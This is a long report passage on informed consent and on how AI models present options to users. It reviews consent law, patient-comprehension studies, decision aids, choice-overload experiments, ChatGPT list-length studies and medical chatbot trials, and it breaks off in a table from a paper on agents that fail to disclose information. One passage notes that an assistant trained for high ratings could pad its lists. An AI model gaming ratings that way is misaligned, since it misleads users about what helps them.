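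Assistants can still recommend different things. One might favor small claims court for the illustrator and another a collection agency, and she could sensibly follow either. Some variety is useful, since a mistake is easier to notice when another system gives different advice. But both assistants should tell her about both options.

A developer could look for contested options by asking specialists whether they would offer each possible alternative in this case and whether they know competent colleagues who would. If most would not offer an option but know such colleagues, *McCulloch* allows a doctor to omit it, but an assistant should name it. The developer could also ask several systems the same question and show specialists every option that appears in one answer but not in another. The specialists could then separate the options an assistant rightly filtered out from those it omitted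 only because it took one side of a professional disagreement.

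## How much do patients understand of what they are told?

A doctor can name every reasonable alternative and still leave the patient unaware of most of them. Researchers have studied this mainly by testing people who agreed to join clinical trials, where a consent form states what they should know.

### What people know after consenting

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled the results of 103 studies of how well trial participants understood what they had agreed to. About three-quarters knew they could leave the trial at any time, and 64 percent knew they could get another treatment if they left. While 67 percent understood the trial's possible risks and side effects, only 55 percent could name at least one risk. Participants were least likely to understand placebos (53 percent) and randomization, the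 assignment of people to treatments by chance (52 percent).

People understood alternatives a little less well than risks. A person also needs to know much more about another treatment than that it exists in order to choose it.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, selected studies more strictly. They left out interviews and surveys that asked people whether they felt informed, and kept 14 studies with published questionnaires. In one, a study of 50 American cancer patients, over 30 percent did not know that alternative treatments were available. Only 20 percent understood that the benefits of the trial treatment were uncertain and that taking part carried extra risks.

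Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood risks and side effects, but the studies they list are more mixed than that. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 7 percent of participants understood the side effects. In a much larger study in Botswana, around 90 percent answered the questions about risk correctly. (The journal PLoS ONE also published an updated meta-analysis in 2024, but its *Retraction* (2025) means that those figures are no longer usable.)

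Some of the variation comes from the tests. Nearly all the questionnaires measured what people remembered, and in one Canadian study people answered between two months and five years after consenting. Someone may understand a trial well when deciding and forget the details later. The wording of the questions also affects scores. In *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)*, participants averaged 33 points out of 100 on alternative treatments, whether they had consented aloud or in writing. Yet both groups averaged at least 75 on almost the same question, about what treatment they could have if they refused to take part.

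People also find facts easier to understand than their implications. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90 percent of the factual questions right, but only about 35 percent of participants correctly answered the one question that required an inference. Because there was only one such question, the low score may reflect how hard that question was. Still, choosing between treatments depends heavily on inference, because the patient has to work out what each fact means for her own life.

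Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients in ordinary care probably understand no more than people in trials, because trial staff may explain things more thoroughly. That is plausible, but ordinary patients don't have to learn about placebos and randomization, the two ideas that confuse people most.

### What doctors mention

Patients may be unaware of an alternative because they forgot it or because nobody told them. Recordings of consultations can help show which. *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (Braddock, Edwards and colleagues, 1999) analyzed audiotapes of 1,057 visits to 124 American surgeons and primary care doctors. The visits contained 3,552 decisions, from booking a follow-up appointment to having an operation. The researchers counted a topic as covered if the doctor or the patient mentioned it even briefly.

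Alternatives came up in 11.3 percent of the decisions. Many of the decisions were minor, such as whether to order routine blood tests, and the researchers didn't expect doctors to discuss alternatives for those. But even among the 217 complex decisions, such as whether to have surgery or prostate cancer screening, alternatives came up in only 29.5 percent, and their pros and cons in 26.3 percent. Doctors checked whether the patient had understood in 6.9 percent of the complex decisions and 1.5 percent of all decisions.

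The tapes date from 1993, and practice may have improved since. The doctors weren't typical, because the original study was about malpractice and half of them were selected for having faced at least two claims. The people coding the tapes often disagreed about whether a doctor had checked the patient's understanding, so that figure is rough. Discussions in longer visits were not significantly more complete than those in shorter ones, which suggests that lack of time was not the main reason for the omissions.

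A more recent survey at a cancer center, *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment* (2021), found that 43 percent of patients said nobody had discussed alternative therapies with them, while 75 percent said the chances and risks of their treatment had been presented well. Some of the 43 percent may have forgotten the discussion, and some may have had no reasonable alternative. Even so, the two answers suggest that a patient can be satisfied with an explanation of one treatment without knowing whether there were others.

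### Plain language and length

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested how much the writing of a consent form affects understanding. They took a real 21-page form for a stroke prevention trial and made two new versions. For the medium version, they cut repetition, put the risks in tables and replaced words such as "reimbursed" with "getting paid back". They based the other version, which was three pages long, on a template by the US Food and Drug Administration. The original required nearly an 11th-grade reading level, while both new versions were below a sixth-grade level. Each of 334 American adults read one form, imagining that they might join the trial, and answered the same 14 questions without looking back at it.

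| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Could name the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Felt well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The medium form differed from the long one in wording, layout and length, so the trial can't show which change helped most. Comparing the medium and short forms is more useful for deciding how much to say. Both used plain language, but people who read the short form scored ten points lower and more of them wanted further information about the trial's procedures, so shortening an explanation helps only up to a point.

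People can overestimate how well they understood, as the last row of the table shows. Readers of the long form felt almost as well informed as readers of the medium one, though they got a third of the questions wrong. An Argentine study in Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's review found a wider gap. In that study, 51 percent of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 percent scored high on a test.

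Changing the medium seems to matter less than changing the writing. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* compared text alone with text plus a video featuring a physician, a patient or an animation. Between 84 and 87 percent of each group passed the comprehension test, with no significant differences. Most people passed with text alone, so the videos had little room to help.

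### Decision aids and teach-back

The best evidence that people can learn about their options comes from studies of decision aids. These are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a particular decision and the benefits and harms of each, and often help people work out what matters to them. The 2024 review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* covers 209 studies, which involved 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. It comes from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence.

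*The Meaning of Screening*, a study of an educational game about prenatal tests, summarizes the review's main results. Decision aids raised knowledge by 12 points on a 100-point scale and made people 1.94 times as likely to judge the risks accurately. If 30 out of 100 patients would normally judge them accurately, about 58 would with an aid. People were more likely to choose in line with their values when the aid included exercises to clarify those values. The review found no evidence that the aids increased anxiety or regret. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that they did not make consultations much longer.

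The comparison groups in Cochrane's *decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions* received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing, so part of the benefit may come from giving people any organized information at all. The 12-point gain is also an average, and it can leave people far from full understanding.

*Making sense of diabetes medication decisions*, a randomized trial of an aid that doctors and patients used together, shows that patients can miss much of what they are told. The researchers listed 11 topics that a good conversation should cover. With the aid, 68 percent of the recorded conversations covered more than seven of them, compared with 42 percent without it. But patients' scores on a knowledge test rose only from 45 to 52 percent.

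The aid in that trial didn't change which treatments people chose. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for cancer screening, where decision aids improved knowledge but had no significant effect on how many people were screened. An aid can succeed without changing choices, since a well-informed person may make the same choice as before and have better reasons for it.

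Another method is teach-back, in which the doctor asks the patient to explain the information in her own words and then corrects any mistakes. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) includes it, as "repeat-back", among the ways to make sure that patients understand. Researchers have run far fewer trials of it than of decision aids. Teach-back exposes a misunderstanding while the doctor can still correct it, whereas a questionnaire after the decision comes too late to help that patient.

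A language model could do something similar. Allen and colleagues propose that a model used in medical consent write a report of its conversation with the patient and mark anything the patient seems not to have understood, so that the doctor can concentrate on those points. The design has not been tested, so we don't yet know whether the model would mark the right points.

### Does the legal standard change anything?

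Hall mentions early studies that found little difference in how doctors talked to patients under the two main standards. Those studies are more than forty years old. One of the works Hall cites consists of surveys, which record what people say about consent rather than what happens in the consultation. The studies also do not show what patients know.

Both standards regulate what the doctor says, which is a reason to expect little effect on understanding. Hall explains that under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a doctor must make reasonable efforts to convey the information, which includes allowing for a patient's poor English. But the doctor is not liable merely because the patient failed to understand. Hall considers actual understanding an admirable goal that would not work as a legal minimum.

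Koch would keep the duty to disclose but also let patients sue if they did not understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. In her view, current law encourages doctors to protect themselves by disclosing too much, which makes it harder for patients to understand. Her view seems to conflict with the tapes that Braddock and colleagues analyzed, where doctors said too little. Both could be true, since a hospital can give a surgical patient a long form that few people read, while a doctor adjusting someone's blood pressure pills mentions no alternative. In *Knowledge and associated factors of patients toward informed consent*, a survey of 298 women who had surgery at an Ethiopian hospital, only nine had read the consent form.

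Courts applying Koch's rule would face the hindsight problem raised in *Scott v. Bradford*, because they would rely partly on what patients say after a treatment has gone wrong. An AI developer can avoid this problem by testing readers' understanding before anything has happened to them.

Consent rules for research have not obviously produced better understanding. Tam and colleagues found that the share of trial participants who understood what they had agreed to did not rise over 30 years. Trials may have become harder to explain in that time, so the rules may still have had some effect. But the finding gives little reason to think that more disclosure rules alone would improve understanding.

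### The case against mandated disclosure

Two American law professors, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), take this argument much further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They discuss informed consent alongside loan terms, standard contracts and police warnings to suspects, where lawmakers also require one party to give another a standard set of facts. They argue that such requirements regularly fail, usually take more money, effort and time than their benefits justify, and can displace better kinds of regulation.

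They think the method is prone to fail by design because it depends on five steps. The lawmaker has to choose the right facts, the discloser has to present them properly, and the recipient has to read, understand and use them. If each step worked 80 percent of the time, the whole sequence would work only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). Improving one step, such as the wording, therefore helps less than one might hope if the others stay the same.

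Decision aids give people information and measurably increase what they know. This is compatible with the argument of Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who accept that information can help people decide but criticize the standard disclosures required by law. Decision aids are usually built around one decision, and researchers have tested them on patients. Their success suggests that the quality of an explanation matters more than whether the law requires it.

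Disclosure may still be useful when patients understand little of it. Koch lists other purposes of consent, including preventing fraud and duress and encouraging doctors to make ethical decisions. A surgeon who must name the alternatives has to think of them first. A patient who remembers only the words "hormone treatment" can look them up later or ask someone with medical knowledge about them. Hall quotes a presidential commission that called the law a "moral teacher" because its rules remind doctors and the public that the decision belongs to the patient.

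These are good reasons to name an option even if many people won't take it in, but weaker reasons to describe each one at length, because a patient needs only the name to look a treatment up.

Some steps that fail in mandated disclosure work more reliably when someone asks an AI assistant a question, because the user wants the answer, has chosen when to ask and can ask what a word means. But a developer that made its assistant list at least five options in every answer would repeat the lawmaker's mistake of fixing the content in advance for millions of people with different questions.

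### What should a developer measure?

Counting the options in an assistant's answers is not enough to check its range, though it is the simplest method. In the diabetes trial, conversations covered many more topics, but patients learned only slightly more. User ratings aren't enough either, given how many readers of the long consent form felt well informed. Allen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people overrate their understanding of a subject when they believe they have access to experts who understand it. An assistant that is always available could have the same effect.

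A developer could instead copy the design that Emanuel and colleagues used. It would show different versions of an answer to different groups, take the answer away and ask everyone the same questions. For an answer about recovering a deposit from a landlord, the test might ask:

- What could this tenant do?
- What is the main advantage and drawback of each option?
- Which option would make most sense if the tenant had to move abroad next week?

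The last question requires an inference, which a reader who has only memorized the list will find difficult.

The questions should cover every option that matters to the decision, including any that a version leaves out. Otherwise, an answer can score higher by omitting options. Suppose five options matter to the tenant. One answer lists all five, and readers can later explain two of them on average. Another lists only one, and every reader can explain it. If readers are tested only on the options their answer listed, the first answer scores 40 percent and the second scores 100 percent, even though readers of the first understand twice as many options.

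The developer should also score awareness separately from detailed understanding. Two-step disclosure aims to make users aware of all the important options but give them detailed knowledge of only a few, so a single average would understate how well this method works.

An assistant can use a mild form of teach-back when the stakes are high, though the same check would be annoying for a question about a light bulb. The assistant could ask the tenant which option seems best and why. A mediator only helps the two sides reach an agreement, so if the tenant chooses mediation because "the mediator will order him to pay", the assistant knows its explanation failed and can correct the mistake before the tenant acts on it.

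## Do more options lead to better choices?

A person can understand every option and still choose badly or put off choosing. Choice overload occurs when having more options makes people choose worse, feel less satisfied with their choice or fail to choose at all. If it were common, an assistant that named every option a reasonable person would want to know about might leave users worse off. Researchers have looked for it among doctors, patients, shoppers and, since 2023, people reading answers from ChatGPT.

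### A second drug for a bad hip

In *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) mailed an invented case to family doctors in Ontario, and 287 replied. The patient had osteoarthritis and long-standing hip pain, and the doctors had to decide whether to start a new drug. Half of them could prescribe one drug or none, while the others could prescribe either of two similar drugs or none. The share of doctors who prescribed a drug was 72 percent when one was available and only 53 percent when two were.

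Adding the second drug raised the share of doctors who prescribed no drug from 28 to 47 percent. This is hard to justify, because a doctor who prefers the first drug to no drug might switch to the second if it looks better, but has no reason to reject both. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors found it hard to choose between the drugs and avoided the choice by prescribing neither.

Similar effects appeared when 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons decided which patients should have artery surgery first, and when 41 Ontario legislators considered closing a hospital. The legislators were more likely to close no hospital when they had two candidates instead of one, though only 32 percent of those contacted replied. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes the researchers' caution that such effects are "often mild and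 by no means rampant in medical decisions".

Two later studies did not reproduce the hip result. Roswarski, in *Human decision-making in medicine*, gave the case to 190 physicians and found them equally likely to prescribe whether the case offered one drug or two. In 2025 Altinger, Maher and colleagues, in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, reported the opposite of the original result. Their 402 American doctors each saw an updated hip case and a new case about a patient with back pain who wanted more oxycodone, an opioid. In the new case, a computer alert suggested one or more anti-inflammatory drugs instead.

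| New drugs offered | Hip case: started one | Back case: chose one over the opioid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| 2 | 67.8% | 55.2% |
| 3 | not tested | 58.8% |
| 4 | not tested | 55.2% |

Careless clicking can't explain this pattern. If doctors had picked at random in the back case, the share choosing a new drug would have kept rising, from 50 percent with one on offer to 67 percent with two, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four. The actual share stopped rising once two new drugs were on offer.

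Altinger and colleagues suggest that the doctors sorted the list into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and that seeing several drugs of one type made that type look recommended. If so, the doctors were still choosing between only two kinds of option. The researchers deliberately made the extra drugs alike, so the trial can't show what happens when a list contains treatments as different as exercise, tablets and surgery. It also can't show which doctors chose better, because either decision was reasonable in both cases.

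The trial undermines the usual lesson from 1995, that doctors should see fewer alternatives. It also suggests that the makeup of a list can matter as much as its length. Altinger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum and others, in which doctors chose from a menu of prescriptions. Doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment when the menu grouped all the aggressive treatments on one line and gave each preferred treatment its own line.

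*Are More Options Always Better?* (Schwartz and Chapman, 1999) describes the attraction effect, a finding from consumer research that adding an inferior option makes people more likely to choose a particular one of the original options. An assistant that adds a weak option to its answer may therefore be steering the user, even if nobody picks the weak one.

### Fewer treatments on a chart

Women who have had surgery for early breast cancer often have to decide whether to add chemotherapy to hormone therapy. In the 2000s, many doctors used an online calculator that showed a patient's chances on four bars, one each for no further treatment, hormone therapy, chemotherapy, and both. For *Simpler Risk Graphics Can Improve Understanding of the Incremental Benefit*, Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and Ubel (2008) showed 1,619 women different versions of this chart and asked how much benefit chemotherapy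 would add to hormone therapy.

With all four bars, 51 percent of the women answered correctly. According to the University of Michigan's *Tool designed to help guide breast cancer treatment decisions too complex*, 65 percent did when the chart showed only hormone therapy and the combination. When a grid of 100 small rectangles replaced the bars in the two-option chart, 77 percent answered correctly. Women typically took 28 seconds to answer with the grid and 42 seconds with the original four-bar chart.

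The researchers removed the two options because the imaginary patient had a type of tumor for which doctors recommend hormone therapy, and neither option included it. This resembles the professional filter in *McCulloch*, and it suggests that filtering out unsuitable options helps people understand the rest. But the test question was about the two treatments that stayed on the chart. The simpler chart would not have helped a woman who wanted to know how she would do with no treatment. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* also points out that studies of such charts left out side effects, which patients need to know about to decide whether the benefit is worth having.

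A later experiment with the same treatments, *The benefits of discussing adjuvant therapies one at a time* (Zikmund-Fisher, Angott and Ubel, 2011), had some of its 1,781 participants decide about hormone therapy first and chemotherapy second, while others considered everything at once. Those who made one decision at a time understood the statistics better. The format mattered most for women who were less comfortable with numbers. Their interest in chemotherapy depended on the size of its benefit when they made one decision at a time, but was about the same for large and small benefits when they saw everything together.

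All these women were imagining a diagnosis, and a patient frightened by a real one might do worse with any format. Still, the second experiment made the choice easier to understand without hiding a treatment. An assistant can do the same just as easily by splitting a decision into steps.

### Jam, chocolate and an average of zero

The most famous evidence for choice overload is a grocery store experiment that the psychologists Iyengar and Lepper reported in 2000. Their tasting table displayed either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off any jam of that brand. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3 percent of those who stopped there used the coupon to buy a jam, compared with 30 percent of those who stopped at the smaller one.

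Iyengar and Lepper also let people choose a chocolate from 6 or from 30. People with 30 to choose from found choosing more enjoyable, but also more difficult and frustrating. They rated their chocolate 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 among people who chose from 6. When paid for taking part, 12 percent of the people who chose from 30 took a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 48 percent of those who chose from 6.

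Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that a version of the jam study in a German supermarket, with about twice as many participants as the original, found no harm from the larger display. Attempts to repeat the results with chocolates and jelly beans also failed. Some stores that cut their product range sold more, but many sold less or about the same.

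Scheibehenne and colleagues then combined 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. Most measured whether people chose anything or how satisfied they were with their choice. The combined effect was 0.02 standard deviations in the direction of overload (95 percent confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), compared with 0.77 in the original jam study. Published experiments were more likely to find overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments were more likely to find it than newer ones. Both patterns suggest that striking early results had made the effect look more common than it is.

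An average of zero can hide effects that cancel out, and some experiments had large positive or negative effects. In two experiments from 2003, the marketing researcher Alexander Chernev offered people 4 or 16 chocolates. Those who had an ideal chocolate in mind did better with the larger selection, and those who didn't did worse. Across all the experiments, people with expertise or clear preferences benefited from more options.

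The amount of detail may matter too. Greifeneder, Scheibehenne and Kleber asked people to choose a pencil from 6 or from 30. The larger selection reduced satisfaction by 0.81 standard deviations when the descriptions covered six features of each pencil, but did no harm when they covered only one. An experiment with music players produced the same pattern, with no overload at four features per player and moderate overload at nine. Another experiment found a very large effect when people had to choose a chocolate in a hurry and almost none when they could take their time, but it had only about 20 people in each comparison.

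A 2015 meta-analysis by Chernev and two colleagues found that four factors reliably affect choice overload: how complex the set of options is, how difficult the task is, how unsure people are of their preferences, and what they are trying to achieve by looking at the options. *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), which builds simulated users, cites the meta-analysis as evidence that people who are surer of what they want are less prone to overload. It also cites research in which extra features improved decisions by helping people tell the options apart. Detail can therefore be useful to a reader comparing three treatments, who may need to know the side effects of each, even though a reader facing thirty may give up.

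### What survives

Adding options doesn't generally stop people from choosing or make them less happy with their choice, but it sometimes does when they have no clear preferences or must compare many options in detail. The 2010 meta-analysis could not identify conditions sufficient to produce overload, but the 2015 one found factors that reliably make it more or less likely.

These experiments also provide little evidence about the lists an assistant usually has to consider. The small selections averaged seven options and the large ones 34, so an answer with seven options would count as short. Only six of the comparisons that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected had a small selection of two or three options. Five leaned toward the longer list. The sixth, which leaned toward the shorter one, compared 3 products with 10, a realistic difference between two answers from an assistant, but it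 had only 69 participants.

Satisfaction is also a poor way to judge a list, because people can't regret missing a better option that nobody mentioned. A list should be judged by how often people end up with the best option, which depends on how likely the list is to include it and how likely the user is to pick it if it is there.

A longer list can lead to better choices even if it is harder to choose from, because it is more likely to include the best option for each user. Suppose a list of three includes the best option for 60 percent of users, and 80 percent of those users pick it, so 48 percent of all users end up with their best option. A list of eight might include it for 90 percent of users, but only 60 percent of those users pick it. The longer list still does better, at 54 percent. If only half of those users picked it, the figure would fall to 45 percent and the shorter list would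 do better. Overload would therefore have to be fairly severe to justify leaving out an option that suits many users, but much less severe if the option suits almost nobody.

### Should doctors have to disclose less?

Gilboa and Pelled (2019), in *The Costs of Having (Too) Many Choices*, argue that informed consent law doesn't account for the burden on patients of choosing among too many treatments. They think the law is based on the mistaken assumption that patients want and need to know about every alternative treatment. They would therefore narrow the doctor's duty to disclose alternatives, and let patients opt out of extensive disclosure and hear about fewer alternatives.

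They accept that people benefit from taking part in a decision, whatever they decide, and would award damages for the loss of that benefit even to a patient who suffered no physical harm. If the patient was physically harmed, they would reduce the damages by an amount reflecting the burden of choosing, which the doctor's silence spared the patient.

In the chocolate experiment, people with more options had more fun but were also more frustrated, which fits the idea that choosing has both benefits and drawbacks. Patients may be unusually vulnerable to overload. A newly diagnosed patient rarely has settled preferences among treatments she has never heard of, and she has to compare each one's risks and side effects.

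But the evidence doesn't justify a narrower duty for everyone. The average effect is about zero, and it comes from selections far larger than the four reasonable treatments in *McCulloch*'s example. The fear of "bombarding" patients is a better reason to limit the detail about each treatment than to leave treatments out. Decision aids present several options at once, and patients who use them learn more, with no evidence of more regret. In *Cocreation with Dutch patients of decision‐relevant information to support shared decision‐making*, breast cancer patients asked for an overview of the treatment options first, with layers of further detail available later. They also wanted to know the benefits and harms of every additional treatment they could have after surgery. Patients who volunteer to help design information may want more of it than most, but their request closely matches two-step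 disclosure.

Letting patients opt for fewer alternatives is easier to defend than narrowing the duty to disclose, because the experiments show that people differ. A patient who knows he wants to avoid surgery may benefit from hearing about every other treatment, while another with the same illness finds it exhausting to hear about a third. A narrower duty would apply to both patients, but an opt-out would apply only to the one who asked the doctor to stop.

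The proposal to reduce damages looks hard to apply. A court would have to put a monetary value on the difficulty of a decision the patient never got to make. The research doesn't provide that value, and if the drawbacks and benefits of extra options roughly cancel out for most people, there would usually be little to subtract from the damages.

### When ChatGPT writes the list

An assistant can produce sixty suggestions as easily as three. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five online experiments on how American adults react to short and long lists of suggestions. In the first, 265 people looked at a screenshot in which ChatGPT recommended 3, 10, 20 or 30 popular songs. Average satisfaction rose from 4.3 out of 7 for three songs to 4.9 for thirty. The upward trend was statistically significant, but the differences between the four groups were not.

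The participants also rated the number of songs on a scale where 4 meant "optimal". Ten songs came closest, at 4.3, while three scored 2.9 and thirty scored 4.7. So people were slightly more satisfied with a list they also considered a bit too long. In the second experiment, sixty songs scored higher than three on satisfaction, intention to buy a song and how accurate the recommendations seemed.

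That last result is a reason for caution, because sixty suggestions aren't necessarily more accurate than three. If readers take length as a sign of quality, training an assistant to earn high ratings could lead it to give longer lists whether or not they help anyone.

In the third experiment, 440 people imagined planning a trip to Kyoto and getting suggestions from either ChatGPT or a friend who knew the city. They rated how much they wanted to visit the recommended places:

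| Places suggested | By ChatGPT | By a friend |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.84 | 5.64 |
| 20 | 5.05 | 5.80 |
| 70 | 5.28 | 5.24 |

A list of 70 places was too long when it came from a friend, but not when it came from ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues think a long list from ChatGPT seems more useful because people expect its suggestions to be personalized and accurate. But the evidence that longer lists from ChatGPT are better was weak. The difference between 3 and 70 places narrowly missed statistical significance, and a fourth experiment found practically no difference between 10 and 60. In that experiment, people reacted much worse to 60 places than to 10 when the list came from an online travel agency.

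In the last experiment, people said whom they would consult. When they wanted up to five places to visit, 81 percent chose a friend and 7 percent chose ChatGPT. When they wanted up to fifty, 69 percent chose a friend and 15 percent chose ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues call this a general preference for ChatGPT, but most people chose a friend in both cases. The experiments date from early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old, so people may feel differently about it now.

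The experiments show that people tolerate long lists from ChatGPT and may slightly prefer them. They don't show that people choose better from long lists, since none of the participants bought a song or went to Kyoto. A poor choice of song or temple is also easy to make up for, because a tourist can visit several temples, while a patient usually has to commit to one treatment.

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested recommendations with explanations written by a language model. It reports that pilot participants felt overwhelmed by six items, so the researchers cut the number to four. They didn't compare six items with four in the experiments themselves, and the pilot doesn't show whether the number of items or the amount of text overwhelmed participants.

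An assistant could also produce a long list and then help the user shorten it. Shin, Kim and colleagues ran five experiments on travelers who used ChatGPT to narrow down its own recommendations. They report that narrowing the options this way had a negative effect, and they favor having the traveler and ChatGPT share the decision. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found that selections from 150 options were less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents made the whole choice than when people chose for themselves.

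Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the order of a list, its grouping or a recommendation changes how people respond to its length. Designers have advice on this but less evidence. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering varied options but not too many, putting the most likely one first and describing each briefly so that people can tell them apart. The experiments with doctors give some reason to think grouping matters. For example, an answer that lists five kinds of exercise on separate lines and "injections or surgery" together on a sixth may push people toward exercise, even without recommending it.

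A developer could test this with a choice that has a checkable best answer, such as finding the cheapest phone plan for someone who makes many calls abroad. Different users would get 3, 6 or 12 plans, with one line or a full paragraph about each. Some answers would also include a recommendation. The short lists should sometimes leave out the cheapest plan, as real answers sometimes would. The developer could count how many people in each group ended up with the cheapest plan, and compare that with how satisfied they said they were.

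## What do assistants show people now, and what comes of it?

Developers' published rules describe what their assistants should tell people. Several studies measure what assistants actually tell them, and a few also measure how much of the advice people use. Most of this evidence concerns medical questions.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a trial that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in 2026, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command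 R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often and named relevant conditions significantly more often. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the trial, concludes that "people are better off not using chatbots". That fits the result on conditions but overstates the result on actions.

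In the transcripts, the models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. A relevant condition came up in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, which is well below 94.9 percent. The researchers think the main reason is that users and models failed to pass on necessary information.

In roughly half or more of the conversations where the model named a relevant condition, the person's final answer didn't include one. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and 38.7 percent of those were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

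An answer passed if it included any relevant condition, even alongside wrong ones, so someone who listed everything the model suggested would have done about twice as well. But the instructions asked only for conditions that people considered relevant, and some may have deliberately left out a correct suggestion.

The scenarios were also invented. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh of Stanford points out that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with a real headache knows when it started and doesn't have to find that detail in a page of text.

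### Newer models and better-trained users

The Oxford conversations took place from August to October 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones already named a relevant condition nearly every time when given all the facts, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Progress on choosing an action has also been uneven. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in newer ones. The best, o1-mini, was right 74 percent of the time.

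That study involved no human users. A larger trial with people, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, finished in July 2025. Its 6,360 participants looked up health information with either an AI model or a conventional internet search, so its results will help check the Oxford findings.

The best evidence on newer models is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. It uses 100 cases based on real messages in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The researchers listed things a doctor might do in each case, 4,249 across all the cases, and three physicians rated each one. The researchers then asked AI systems for advice on the cases and checked it against the ratings.

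Individual systems gave advice that could lead to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, while doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, in which a system failed to recommend something the patient needed. Telling the systems to be complete improved the general-purpose models but made the specialized medical tools worse.

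This is the strongest evidence that assistants leave out too much, but it should be interpreted carefully. The strict automated grader often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up. An omitted action also isn't always an omitted option in this report's sense. For example, a patient with a suspected urinary infection may need a urine test, an antibiotic and advice about when to come back. Leaving out the test makes the plan incomplete, but it doesn't hide an alternative to the plan.

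Few users seem to check for such gaps. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health information. Thirty had followed the advice, and 12 had checked it against another source.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American physicians wrote plans for the same kind of case, some of them with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their plans, but according to the transcripts, they often left out appropriate recommendations the model had given them. Had they included everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's advice. Old models and a lack of medical training therefore can't fully explain why the Oxford participants had difficulty using what a model told them.

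The loss isn't inevitable, though. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, 77.5 percent of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4 percent without one. In one case, 85.3 percent of the students with the model found the right diagnosis and nobody in the control group did. The students probably knew enough to describe a case well and recognize a good suggestion, but not enough to think of a rare disease on their own.

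### Thinking without telling

An assistant may also have the information a user needs and not pass it on. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer service, where an AI agent can look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds. The comparison with medical consent is closest when, as here, an assistant acts on someone's behalf.

The paper distinguishes five kinds of information that an agent can disclose before the customer decides:

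| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| State correction | The order you think you cancelled has already been delivered |
| Option | These replacements are available |
| Constraint | You can change an order only before it ships |
| Consequence | You will get this much back, by this date |
| Proactive retrieval | Here are your recent orders, which you didn't ask to see |

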